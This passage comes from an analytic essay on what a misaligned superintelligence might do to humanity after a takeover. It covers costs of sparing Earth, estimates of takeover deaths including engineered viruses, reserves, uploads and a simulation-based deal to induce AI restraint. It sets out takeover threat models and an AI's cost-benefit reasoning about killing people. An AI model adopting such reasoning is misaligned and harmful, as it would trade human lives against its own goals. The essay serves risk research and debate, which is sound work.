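Heat would threaten Earth much sooner than darkness. By Drescher's figures, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, and producing it would take about 100 times the energy people use today. If an AI kept its industry on Earth, and energy use started at today's level and doubled every year, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 7°C after ten years. An industry on Earth that used 1% of the Sun's total output would destroy the surface within days.

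The AI would eventually have to move most of its industry into space anyway, because fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would yield only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. How early it moves is what matters for people, because by the time it could block the Sun, it would already have killed them or spent years protecting them from its factories.

Life on a spared Earth might be much like life now, at least at first. People would have the same homes, weather and forests. They would also still get ill, grow old and fight one another, unless the AI cared about more than their survival. The AI would almost certainly stop them from building another superintelligence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expected people to be pets at best, because they could no longer affect the course of civilization, but thought they might still have great freedom in their personal lives.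 People would no longer govern themselves, but many people today have very little say in how they are governed and still live well.

### What keeping people alive would cost

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers the AI's whole expansion through the universe. On that scale, the main drawback of keeping people alive is delay. In the plan that keeps people in their own bodies and delays the AI least, the AI builds at full speed until it can make shelters, slows down while it gets everyone inside, and then resumes, even if the oceans boil. He thinks this would probably set the AI back by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. To save Earth itself, the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space. In the comments under the notes, he put that delay at under three years and probably under one.

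Ord's estimates, of 20 billion reachable galaxies and about three lost per year, make it possible to turn these delays into galaxies.

| What the AI keeps | Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in shelters | 1 month | A quarter of one | 1 in 80 billion |
| Earth, if moving industry is easy | 1 year | 3 | 1 in 7 billion |
| Earth, if moving industry is hard | 3 years | 9 | 1 in 2 billion |

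All of these shares are under a billionth, which agrees with Greenblatt's figure for preserving Earth. If only 4 billion galaxies are within reach, losing nine of them would mean losing about two billionths of the total.

His figure of about a trillionth for uploads is harder to reconstruct. By the same arithmetic, a trillionth pays for a delay of only two or three days, in which the AI would have to find and scan eight billion people. In the comments, Greenblatt himself said that the delays for scanning people and for sheltering them seemed comparable. If so, uploading people saves the AI much less than the thousandfold gap between a billionth and a trillionth suggests. (What life would be like in a shelter, or as an upload, comes up below.)

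Once people are safe, keeping them alive takes almost none of the AI's resources. Greenblatt thinks even giving them a whole star a few decades later would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of those resources. A patient AI would therefore make nearly all of its sacrifice for people in the early years of its expansion.

### Whether slight caring means a slight share

A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought Greenblatt was wrong to go from "slight caring" to a slight share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends all their fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that liked Earth a little could likewise always prefer to have the galaxies. On this view, slight concern matters only if the AI also has something else, such as a taste for variety or less and less use for each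 additional galaxy.

The apple buyer's kind of concern can be called competing concern. An AI acts on it only when doing so is better than every other use of the same resources. Greenblatt has in mind fixed-share concern, to which the AI devotes a set fraction of its resources however useful they would be elsewhere.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI can reach 4 billion galaxies and would lose 4 of them, or one billionth, by sparing Earth.

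| How the AI weighs things | When it spares Earth |
|---|---|
| Linear: every galaxy is worth as much as the last | If it would rather have Earth than 4 more galaxies |
| Logarithmic: every doubling of its galaxies is worth the same | If its weight on Earth is more than about 10⁻⁹ |
| Budgets: each motive gets its own share | If Earth's share is at least 10⁻⁹ |

The logarithmic AI values an outcome at the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies it has, plus some weight *w* if Earth survives. Giving up 4 galaxies lowers the logarithm by ln(4,000,000,000) − ln(3,999,999,996), which is about 10⁻⁹, so any larger *w* saves Earth. The linear AI values an outcome at the number of galaxies, plus *w* if Earth survives, so *w* has to be more than 4. It would have to prefer one inhabited planet to everything it could do with four galaxies, which hold about a trillion stars.

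If the universe were ten times as big, sparing Earth would mean giving up 40 galaxies out of 40 billion. The logarithmic AI would need to give Earth only the same weight as before, and the AI with budgets only the same share. But the linear AI would have to prefer Earth to 40 galaxies, which makes it less likely to spare us.

A commenter on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, and supposed that it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. Killing eight billion people would lose this AI 8 billion points, which is what it gets from 8 million stars. But if it loses three galaxies the size of the Milky Way for every year of delay, it loses 8 million stars in less than six minutes, so it would kill everyone rather than wait longer than that.

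Greenblatt replied to the peaches and apples objection that by slight caring he just means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever one turns out to have. He wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the apple buyer's attitude a slight preference. He accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, since it would have no reason to favour them over anything else it could make from the same atoms. But humans often care in other ways. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

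Several commenters thought this was much too human. One found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to inherit people's insensitivity to scale, because the same trait would make it worse at many other things. Another pointed out that an AI might sincerely try to give each of its concerns a small share but have too many concerns to do so. If it had a trillion equal concerns, each would get a trillionth, which is a thousandth of what Earth needs in the illustration above.

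There is also only one Earth. If tiny motives count, an AI's tiny wish to leave the planet to its inhabitants might be outweighed by a slightly larger wish to make it more beautiful or to perfect its ecosystem. Greenblatt answered that the AI could do what it liked with Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else with fairly few resources.

Greenblatt is right that an AI with fixed-share concern would give up the resources needed to spare Earth, but this is true by definition. It matters more how often an AI's concern takes this form, and the main evidence is again that people's concern sometimes does. Fixed shares seem plausible for an AI of the kind Christiano describes, which has to compromise among many separate wants, or for one that objects to killing whoever is already there. They seem much less plausible for an AI that has thought about its wants and reduced them to a single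 goal. One commenter gave about a 50% chance that AIs would end up maximizing their strongest motive.

### When even a fixed share is not enough

An AI could be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people and still let them die. Estimates of what it would give up by sparing them assume, for instance, that it doesn't care how soon it gets its galaxies. If it valued things 10% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would lose it nearly 1% of everything it wanted, almost nine million times the billionth it was willing to spend. Greenblatt thinks this problem is partly self-correcting. An impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, because much of the value will be gone by the time it wins, and it has more reason to accept a deal from humans.

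A month's delay could also put an AI at a serious disadvantage if several AIs were expanding at once and couldn't agree on a truce. If two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, one that pauses for a month to shelter people ends up half the size of the other and may lose everything. Christiano thought that conflict among AIs was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. An AI with no interest in growth couldn't protect people from such a race just by staying out of it.

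The AI might also never get round to saving Earth. People and organizations are bad at pursuing very small goals that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work, because every project takes some attention and organizing. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely for an AI that is already running an enormous industrial expansion. The commenter who raised the peaches and apples had a related worry about AIs that choose somewhat at random. Suppose an AI would choose to save Earth one time in ten if it could do so in a single act. If saving Earth takes ten steps and the AI chooses afresh at each one, the chance falls to one in ten billion. A competent planner would presumably stick to its decision, but keeping the gap in the swarm of collectors might require it to do so many times.

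### Deaths during the takeover

Slight concern protects people least while the AI is still fighting for power. If killing most of humanity raised its chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean an expected loss of 1% of everything it hoped to win, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI might therefore kill billions of people to secure its position and then make some effort to look after the survivors.

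Nobody knows how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt thinks it could be most people or almost no one. Weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they would have more to fear from human resistance, and earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. One commenter thought an engineered virus was the obvious choice for any AI with enough robots to manage without people, because it would simplify planning for every later step.

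Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population. Critics replied that coup leaders need people to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI needs neither. He answered that people respond to mass killing, so an AI that is steadily gaining power may do better to avoid it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the AIs have so much control by the end that killing people hardly affects their chances, and killing them any earlier would only have added risk. Greenblatt also wondered how much more an AI would gain by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%. However, if many rogue AIs are active in different situations, mass death is more likely to help at least one of them.

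Another commenter worried about nuclear weapons, which are deadlier to people than to AIs. An AI might start a war by hacking military software or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter looked into it and largely agreed.

### Greenblatt's estimate line by line

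Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Rebuilding his estimate is still useful because it shows which guesses the total depends on. The whole estimate is conditional on a takeover and uses his broad definition of death.

| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| Small motives aren't enough | 20% |
| Small motives are present and enough | About 70% |
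| The AI has a large motive, worth over a thousandth of its resources | 30% |
| Small motives aren't enough, after allowing for the large ones | 15% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The AI actively wants people dead, or something as bad, and many die | 8% |
| The same, and everyone dies | 4% |
| Average share of people killed by the takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 25% |
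| The takeover itself kills everyone, on the same condition | 5% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | **About 25%** |
| **Average share of people who die** | **About 50%** |

The 70% comes from multiplying 85% by 80%. Large motives and the possibility that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly both raise it slightly, leaving about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people. On average, industry kills about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that, other disasters that kill a large fraction of people for about 7, and milder ones for about 7.

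If the three causes of extinction were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt's estimate is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds roughly 26 percentage points, bringing total expected deaths to about half of everyone alive.

The 85% matters most for a slightly kind AI, but only part of it comes from kindness. Greenblatt also counts AIs that keep people alive because others, such as aliens they expect to meet, would give them something in return. In a later comment, he estimated these separately. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would be a sufficient incentive, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

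If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as before. But Greenblatt agreed that they are linked, because both depend on how common kindness is among minds in general. Without payment, the same method gives only about a 30% chance that the AI's own concern is present and sufficient. His figures also varied within the discussion, and in another comment he put the chance of slight kindness a little above 50%.

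After further thought, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad, from 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, and said that much of his uncertainty was about what should count. A more sceptical commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would care because of preferences left over from training at just 1%. Using figures that low instead of the 85% in Greenblatt's method would make mass death the normal result of a takeover.

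### A more divided forecast

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt's estimate, John Clark Levin expects one extreme or the other. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

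Levin compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because very few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers. He thinks societies fail in a similar way. Hospitals and armies keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths soar. He also expects people to fight back desperately if an AI's industry begins to boil the oceans, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies, since current models that defy people often seem to have taken on a deluded or malicious persona.

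His objection is strongest against the idea that an AI would take power gently and then kill billions of people by accident. If it gave up even a slightly better chance of winning in order to spare people, it should also be willing to wait a month for them afterwards, which is a far smaller sacrifice. But it is easy to imagine an AI that kills people during the takeover and rescues the survivors afterwards. Any fixed-share concern between about a billionth and a hundredth could make both choices worthwhile. If only some people survive, it may well be because the AI killed as many as it needed to and kept the rest.

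## People kept in a reserve: comfortable confinement or neglect

An AI that spares people could keep them in a reserve, with no say over anything outside it. The reserve could be a shelter on a planet too hot to live on, or the whole Earth with a ban on leaving. It could also be a budget of matter and energy, perhaps a few stars' worth, for people to use as they like.

Eight billion people in hastily built shelters would live much like a submarine's crew until the AI made them something better. If people were instead kept on Earth, they might hardly feel confined, since nobody has yet spent much more than a year away from the planet. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* pictured humans living like housecats, mostly cared for, among much more powerful creatures whose actions they can't understand. The commenter called this future "okayish" and thought that even achieving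 this instead of going extinct would be really difficult.

### Why an AI might keep people well

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the optimistic case that people will live about as well as their small share of resources allows. In the comments, its author gave rough odds for the future as a whole: 20% for extinction, 2% for humanity getting a significant part of the reachable universe, and maybe 1% for a future distorted in ways people would reject on reflection. That leaves about 77% for a comfortable reserve.

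The essay's argument begins with why people treat animals badly. Species mostly die out when saving them takes money and coordination, or when people would have to put up with the damage they do. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat, milk and eggs. A mature superintelligence could make whatever it needs without people, so it would gain nothing from working them hard or packing them into sheds. In the essay's view, the same difference separates this future from the way conquerors treated the conquered and upper classes treated lower ones.

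The next step in the argument is that once an AI has decided to keep people, keeping them well takes few extra resources. Human hospitals are expensive because doctors and equipment are scarce. A superintelligence would be limited only by matter, energy and time, and caring for people would use a fraction of the share it had already given them. It could leave some of their problems unsolved so that they still had challenges. The essay suggests that an AI could shape the whole world and still leave people's decisions to them, just as the laws of physics govern everything people do without coercing them.

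But an AI can't give people more matter and energy without keeping less for itself. People who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the AI's would be limited by their share. After the stars burn out, a smaller store of energy would also mean shorter lives or fewer people.

The limit on population could arrive much sooner. Suppose that the population doubles every 50 years, roughly as it did between the 1970s and the 2020s, that each star can support 10 billion people, and that travel takes no time.

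| What people have | When it is full |
|---|---|
| Earth alone, with room for 10 billion | 16 years |
| A trillionth of the AI's total (1 billion stars) | About 1,500 years |
| A billionth (1 trillion stars) | About 2,000 years |
| Everything within reach (10²¹ stars) | About 3,500 years |

These dates show that no share, however large, allows a population to keep doubling for long, but they aren't forecasts, because travel would slow this growth enormously. If people were confined to Earth and the AI cured ageing, the problem would be urgent, because someone would have to decide who could have children.

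One commenter on the essay thought the arrangement was very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less and share power with it if it valued them a little more. That seems too pessimistic. An AI that gave people a fixed share of its resources would keep them in a reserve whether that share was a billionth or a thousandth, which is a millionfold range.

Another commenter brought up indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do any better than humans have. The essay's author agreed that the argument fails unless the AI cares at least slightly, and that needing few resources to keep humans alive helps only up to a point. It also matters what the AI cares about. The essay compares it to people who wouldn't want a civilization of octopuses to die out *or* be treated poorly. If an AI cares about both survival and treatment,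 a decent life follows fairly easily, but if it cares only about survival, it isn't given a reason to provide decent lives just because they take few resources.

### Would an AI have a use for people?

The contrast with factory farming rests on a correct account of why farms are cruel. Farmers mostly don't want chickens to suffer, and few would keep chickens if they could grow the meat more cheaply without them. But having a substitute isn't enough if it costs more. Companies can already grow meat from cells, and farmers still kill tens of billions of animals a year. The argument therefore applies to an AI that no longer needs people for anything, but not necessarily to one that has only just taken over.

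One writer argued in 2026 that, for this reason, a barely superhuman AI would cause more suffering than a far stronger one. People breed some dogs into shapes that cause the dogs chronic pain, because people have no other way to get what they want from a dog. A weak superintelligence might similarly need humans for labour or to study human behaviour. If training had left it with a distorted preference about human-like creatures, it would have to use actual humans to satisfy that preference, while a stronger AI could build something else. It would also have to fight a long war, whereas the stronger AI might kill everyone in hours or days. The writer concluded that if alignment is going to fail, it would be better for it to fail later, with more capable AIs.

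This conclusion assumes that the AI wins in the end. A weak AI's failed attempt could frighten people into preventing the next one, and the writer accepted this as the best objection to acting on the argument. The conclusion also assumes that whatever the stronger AI builds in place of humans wouldn't suffer, though the writer admitted that it might.

The extra suffering may also be brief. When a commenter objected that an AI might simply want people to suffer, the writer answered that the AI's strength makes little difference in that case, because a weak AI would grow into a strong one and the transition would hardly matter. But an AI that needs human workers would also grow stronger, and would then stop needing them. Years of forced labour would be horrible, but a reserve might last for millions of years, so how people fared there would matter far more to the total.

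Even so, the transition is a weak point in the optimistic case. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* itself says the first AIs with human-level abilities might hold back from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they wouldn't know how to align it either. If such AIs had already taken power, people could spend those decades under rulers that still had a use for human labor. Good robots would shorten this dangerous period, but nobody knows by how much.

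A mature AI might also keep people for purposes that only real people can serve. One reader of the essay suggested that an AI could find humans far more interesting than they find themselves, and might want to watch how far they get. Another thought it might keep them to prove its trustworthiness to aliens or to its own later versions. In a separate debate about whether rich people who controlled AI would be good to everyone else, one participant noted that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better. Another replied that the powerful want to feel dominant, which requires people beneath them. An AI could conceivably pick up this desire from human writing, just as it could pick up kindness.

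Pets, zoo animals and laboratory mice are a closer comparison for these motives than farm animals are. People keep them out of affection or curiosity, and how they treat the animal depends on which motive they have. The essay gives a good reason to think the biggest cause of exploitation would go away, but the mixture of smaller causes that would remain is much harder to predict.

### Whether a trillionth buys a small utopia

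In the comments under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, one participant worried that Christiano was making a takeover sound too attractive. A trillionth of kindness seems to imply a small utopia where everyone alive has a long and happy life. Given Christiano's 50% chance that a takeover kills billions of people, a reader could easily conclude that it offers even odds of death or paradise. That might look better than stopping AI development indefinitely, in which case most people would probably die of old age.

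The participant thought the good outcome of that gamble was largely imaginary. If an AI could end up with a trillionth part of kindness, it could also end up with a trillionth part of other human tastes, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or exercising arbitrary power. For purely selfish reasons, the participant might rather be killed than find out how an AI with all of these desires would act.

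Christiano replied that he was arguing only against complete indifference, not predicting a utopia. He thought it totally plausible that an AI would care about people in ways that conflict with what those people want. His 50% estimate already included AIs that wanted people dead, AIs that killed many people while fighting for power, and AIs that cared a bit but failed to coordinate.

He did think spite was less likely than kindness, because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from spite during training. The other participant suggested that developers might produce spite by training AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or by trying to teach an AI a sense of justice. It is easy to imagine the second going wrong, since the human sense of justice includes a wish to see wrongdoers punished.

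A third participant argued that an AI could give a trillionth of its resources to what people want and still not give them good lives, because it may have stronger preferences about them. For example, it might give a billionth of its resources to experiments on how they cope with hardship. If both preferences concern the same eight billion people, the AI will usually act on the stronger one. If human-like creatures would serve equally well, the AI could build some for the experiments and leave the original people in peace, but those creatures would still face the hardship.

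So the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Slight kindness, as Christiano defined it, leads to a small utopia when nothing interferes. They disagreed about what else would likely come with it, and evidence about slight kindness alone can't settle that.

### An AI that keeps the species and neglects its members

An AI might also want humanity to exist without caring how anyone's life goes. People often treat wild animals this way. In the winter of 1981–82, an eye infection spread among the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park, and more than half the herd died. Park officials could have tried to treat the sheep but left them alone, because they regarded disease as part of nature. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston defended the decision. He cared about the herd and its future, and he thought coping with disease was part of how wild sheep stay fit to survive.

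Someone can also care about animals without caring whether their species survives. One commenter under Soares's post loathed factory farming, wished chickens well, and would have spent a large part of a personal fortune to end their mistreatment, but wouldn't have minded a future with no chickens. An AI that cared about humans in this way might let humanity die out painlessly, while an AI like the park might preserve the species in misery.

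In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky say they think an AI is unlikely to have a conservationist drive. Even the human drive is uneven, they say, because people's other tastes influence it. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. An AI with a similar drive would probably preserve the parts of human life that appealed to it. It might be devoted to preserving human languages, for example, but not care whether people had toothache.

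It might not need many people, either. By an old rule of thumb in conservation biology, about 500 breeding individuals are enough to keep a species genetically healthy in the long run. An AI that wanted only to save the species could therefore let more than 99.99999% of humanity die and still achieve its goal.

An AI that left everyone alive could still do them terrible harm by taking the things they depend on. If it took the mines, power stations and factories and left people the land, they would lose the synthetic fertilizer that feeds roughly half the world, which is made in large chemical plants that run mostly on natural gas. In 1800, before this fertilizer existed, the world had about one billion people. Survivors would know more about farming and hygiene than people did then, but billions could still starve. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before growing up,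 and an AI that wanted to keep humans in their natural state might consider such deaths part of that state.

People couldn't simply rebuild, because the AI would guard against their creating a rival superintelligence. The easiest way to prevent that would be to ban advanced computers and perhaps much else, including tools that medicine needs. A zoo has to feed its animals because it has taken away their ability to feed themselves. An AI that confined people and limited their technology would be responsible for their illnesses in the same way, whether or not it saw it that way.

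The reserve could also have a terrible government. An AI that cared only about humanity's continued existence would have no objection to a dictatorship, and might find one convenient for enforcing its ban on computers. Dictators have usually lost power because they died, lost a war or faced a revolt. No foreign army would invade a reserve, and a ruler with access to the AI's medicine might never die. Soares had a related fear, that an AI would fence people in and then give them great power inside the fence before they were wise enough to use it.

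An AI might even neglect people out of respect. Another participant in that discussion suggested that the simplest way to be kind to weaker beings is to give them some resources and never interfere in their world. The participant acknowledged that a world left alone can still go badly wrong, and gave humanity's present danger from AI as an example. People in such a reserve would largely govern themselves, but they would get no outside help during a plague.

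In *The Quiet Extinction*, an unsigned thought experiment set in 2040, neglect ends in extinction. An AI that bears people no ill will makes them unimportant and fails to maintain the conditions in which they go on raising children and building things, and humanity gradually dies out. The piece offers no evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates why neglect needn't be a stable outcome: a species that nobody looks after can die out in a reserve as well as in the wild.

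The likelihood of neglect depends on what the AI cares about. An AI that spent even a trillionth of its resources on what people want would cure their cholera, because doing so would take so few resources. An AI that valued the human species, human culture or the natural course of human history could leave people sick, since none of these requires that anyone be comfortable. Human conservationists mostly have this second kind of concern. If AIs learn their concern for weaker creatures from people, neglect seems at least as likely as cruelty.

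### Living in comfortable captivity

Suppose the AI looks after people, and they are healthy, safe and reasonably free inside the reserve. If a life is good to the extent that it feels good, most of them could have very good lives. People who remembered the takeover might grieve for those who died in it and fear the AI for the rest of their lives, but their great-grandchildren might rarely think about the takeover.

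If a good life means getting what one wants, those great-grandchildren are a harder case, because captivity would have shaped what they want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thought a preference counts for less when it has adapted to a lack of options without the person noticing. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar point about lasting poverty. People with little hope of anything better often learn to want only what seems possible and to take pleasure in small mercies. Judging their lives by how many of their desires were fulfilled would badly understate what they were missing.

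But adapting to limits isn't always a mistake. Most people today don't want to visit another galaxy, partly because they can't, and few would think their lives are going badly for that reason. One test of whether contentment is a mistake is whether the person would still turn down the wider world if the AI offered it and described it honestly. Many people might choose to stay on a fenced Earth, but probably far fewer would stay in a shelter or under rulers they couldn't remove.

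The third account counts freedom as good in itself, and philosophers disagree about whether this applies to captive animals. Alasdair Cochrane argued in 2009 that captivity doesn't in itself harm most animals, because they can't form and revise plans for their own lives. In his view, they need freedom only insofar as they suffer without it. Lori Gruen, who edited *The Ethics of Captivity* (2014), thinks even a well-fed animal can lose something important when its keepers make its choices for it.

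Both views would count against confining people, because people make plans. But an AI could reason like Cochrane and reach a different conclusion. An AI that plans over billions of years might see a human career the way a farmer sees a cow's search for grass, and not count it as a plan. It would then see nothing wrong with keeping people in a comfortable reserve, just as many kind people see nothing wrong with a good zoo.

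The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master isn't free, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Everyone in a reserve would be in that position permanently, even if the AI never interfered. They could have elections, courts and a free press, but only as long as the AI allowed it.

This is a real loss, but life would probably still be worth living. For much of the world's population, a fenced Earth with good medicine and decent local government could be better than life today.

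### Why happy confinement could still be a catastrophe

Some people would regard even this future as one of the worst things that could happen. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the study of existential risks, defines them to include both human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A comfortable reserve fits that definition even if everyone in it is happy. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt similarly expects a takeover to make the future much less good even if humanity survives.

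*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is optimistic about life in the reserve, but it also argues that building AI quickly is a terrible choice. People might get their small share within ten years. If they waited a thousand years until they could build superintelligence safely, they could have nearly everything. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, so they would lose about 3,000 of Ord's 20 billion by waiting, or one in seven million. In a reserve with a billionth of the total, they would have only about 20 galaxies.

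The usual objection to a thousand-year pause on AI is that some other disaster might destroy humanity in the meantime. The essay's answer is that nearly all such disasters would be man-made, and that a world able to enforce the pause could probably prevent them too. That is plausible for engineered plagues, which would call for similar international controls. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a government strong enough to enforce the pause that long could itself be such a disaster.

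Christiano said that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of dying. If alarm at losing control and alarm at dying simply add up, then he considers losing control about 43% as bad as certain death. The 70% was an offhand figure, and he may not have meant it to be used in calculations. But it suggests that he would find a takeover very alarming even if he were sure that everyone would survive.

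People who care mainly about those already alive can reasonably disagree. An 80-year-old with cancer will not live to see the year 3000 under any policy, but a reserve with superb medicine could give that person centuries. According to the essay, most of the remaining arguments for speed are of this kind, and probably few of the people who make them have thought them through, since hardly any have arranged to have their bodies frozen in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

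## People stored, simulated or traded

A reserve needs space and upkeep for as long as people live there. An AI that wanted to do less could scan everyone's brain, let the bodies die and keep the scans. It could run the scans as uploads straight away, or rebuild the people millions of years later if it had a reason to.

### Why scans might suit a stingy AI

Scanning people could delay the AI about as long as sheltering them, so any large saving would come later. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes estimated how much computing an AI gives up for each person it keeps in a body. A kilogram of matter might support 10³⁵ operations a second, and a minimally comfortable person might need 8,000 kg of matter. In each second of that person's life, the same matter could have performed nearly 10³⁹ operations, which would take all existing computers about three billion years. If an upload needed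 10¹⁸ operations a second, that matter could run nearly 10²¹ people.

An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for people could ignore the extra resources that bodies need compared with uploads, because that share would easily be enough for bodies. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would care a great deal about the difference, but it might then decide not to run the uploads either.

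Scans would also be useful because the AI has to decide what to do with people before it has explored space and learned whether anyone there would value them. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with good scans could later rebuild the people, and even the Solar System around them, for any customer who didn't insist on the originals.

Nobody knows yet whether a scan could capture a person. Neuroscientists surveyed by brain-preservation researchers gave a median 40% chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that anyone could ever revive a patient preserved this way. A superintelligence could presumably settle the question. If it was in a hurry, it could preserve the brains first and work out how to read them later.

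### Whether the person survives

Greenblatt counts uploading people as death unless they consent or would accept it on reflection, and his rule also covers what happens to them afterwards. Someone who doesn't mind being an upload but would hate the life the AI provides counts as dead. Greenblatt also agreed with a commenter that an upload is dead if the AI pauses it and never restarts it. He didn't expect many such cases, because an AI with any motive to run uploads could do so with almost no resources.

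Consent could be hard to judge. An AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a bare shelter, and life as an upload with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most would probably choose to be uploaded, but the commenter who raised this case called it ambiguous consent at best. Another commenter bet that many people would find uploading more frightening than death, especially religious people who expect their souls to live on. Greenblatt answered that an AI that cared about people's wishes would keep such people in their bodies, since the extra resources needed are small. That seems right for a slightly kind AI, but an AI that kept people only to sell them would have no such reason to respect their wishes.

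Soares, who replied to Greenblatt under the name So8res, expected most versions of this plan to include a step that most people would call death. He asked what death means if the AI sells several copies of someone, or if a copy first wakes up in an alien zoo billions of years later. The aliens might distort the person's mind before restoring it. He was willing to acknowledge that some people think such sales are likely, but he didn't think they were worth mentioning when explaining the basic danger.

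Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, and Gäb (2023) asks in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* whether someone could survive bodily death by uploading. On the psychological view, people continue as long as their memories, character and plans do, so a good enough upload would be the same person. On the biological view, a person is a living animal and dies with the body. Others think survival depends on some further fact that no scan could reveal, such as whether the soul moves to the upload.

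Copying is a problem for the psychological view. If an AI runs two uploads from one scan, they can't both be the original person, because they are different people and one could die while the other lived on. An embryo that splits into identical twins raises much the same puzzle. Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone carries on one's memories and character, not identity. More than one person could do this.

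In a 2020 survey, 40% of the academic philosophers who answered thought that a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter would kill the traveller, while 35% thought the traveller would survive. Just over half thought that uploading would kill the person, and about a quarter thought the person would survive. Many of them would therefore regard a world of happy uploads as one where humanity had died out and been replaced by very good copies.

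### Others who might pay

An AI with no kindness could still keep scans of people to sell. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens, or AIs built by aliens, that cared or were curious about humans. They could trade territory or materials for the scans. Soares accepts that this might happen, and adds that people would then owe their survival to the compassion of aliens, after humanity had lost everything else.

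Greenblatt also thinks an AI might spare people because of acausal trade, which means making deals with civilizations it will never meet or contact. A distant civilization might use some of its resources for the AI's goals because it has predicted that the AI will spare people in return. Neither side can check that the other has kept the deal, so each has to be very good at predicting what the other would do. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism depended on trade, Greenblatt guessed 60%, with the AI's own kindness making up the rest.

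### The simulation argument

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes a concrete version of such a deal. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. It requires some civilization like ours to succeed in aligning its AI, even if ours fails. Matolcsi proposes that the successful civilization do the following:

1. It uses a small part of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
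2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.
3. They hope it will prevent rival AIs but otherwise leave people alone, and will rewrite its own code so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes smart enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. If it does, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

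A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants only paperclips and thinks its world is simulated with probability *p*. Sparing people gains it ten planets if the world is simulated and loses it one planet if the world is real. It should spare them if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. By the time it has spread far enough to be sure that its world is real, it has made itself unable to harm people.

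Matolcsi admits that the title is a little misleading, because nobody tricks the AI. People in luckier worlds give up planets so that people in unluckier ones survive. Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets only if it left people alone, and fewer if it killed some of them during the takeover. An AI that killed everyone but ran their uploads would get two planets, and only if the uploads had experiences like the originals'.

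### Soares's objections and the replies

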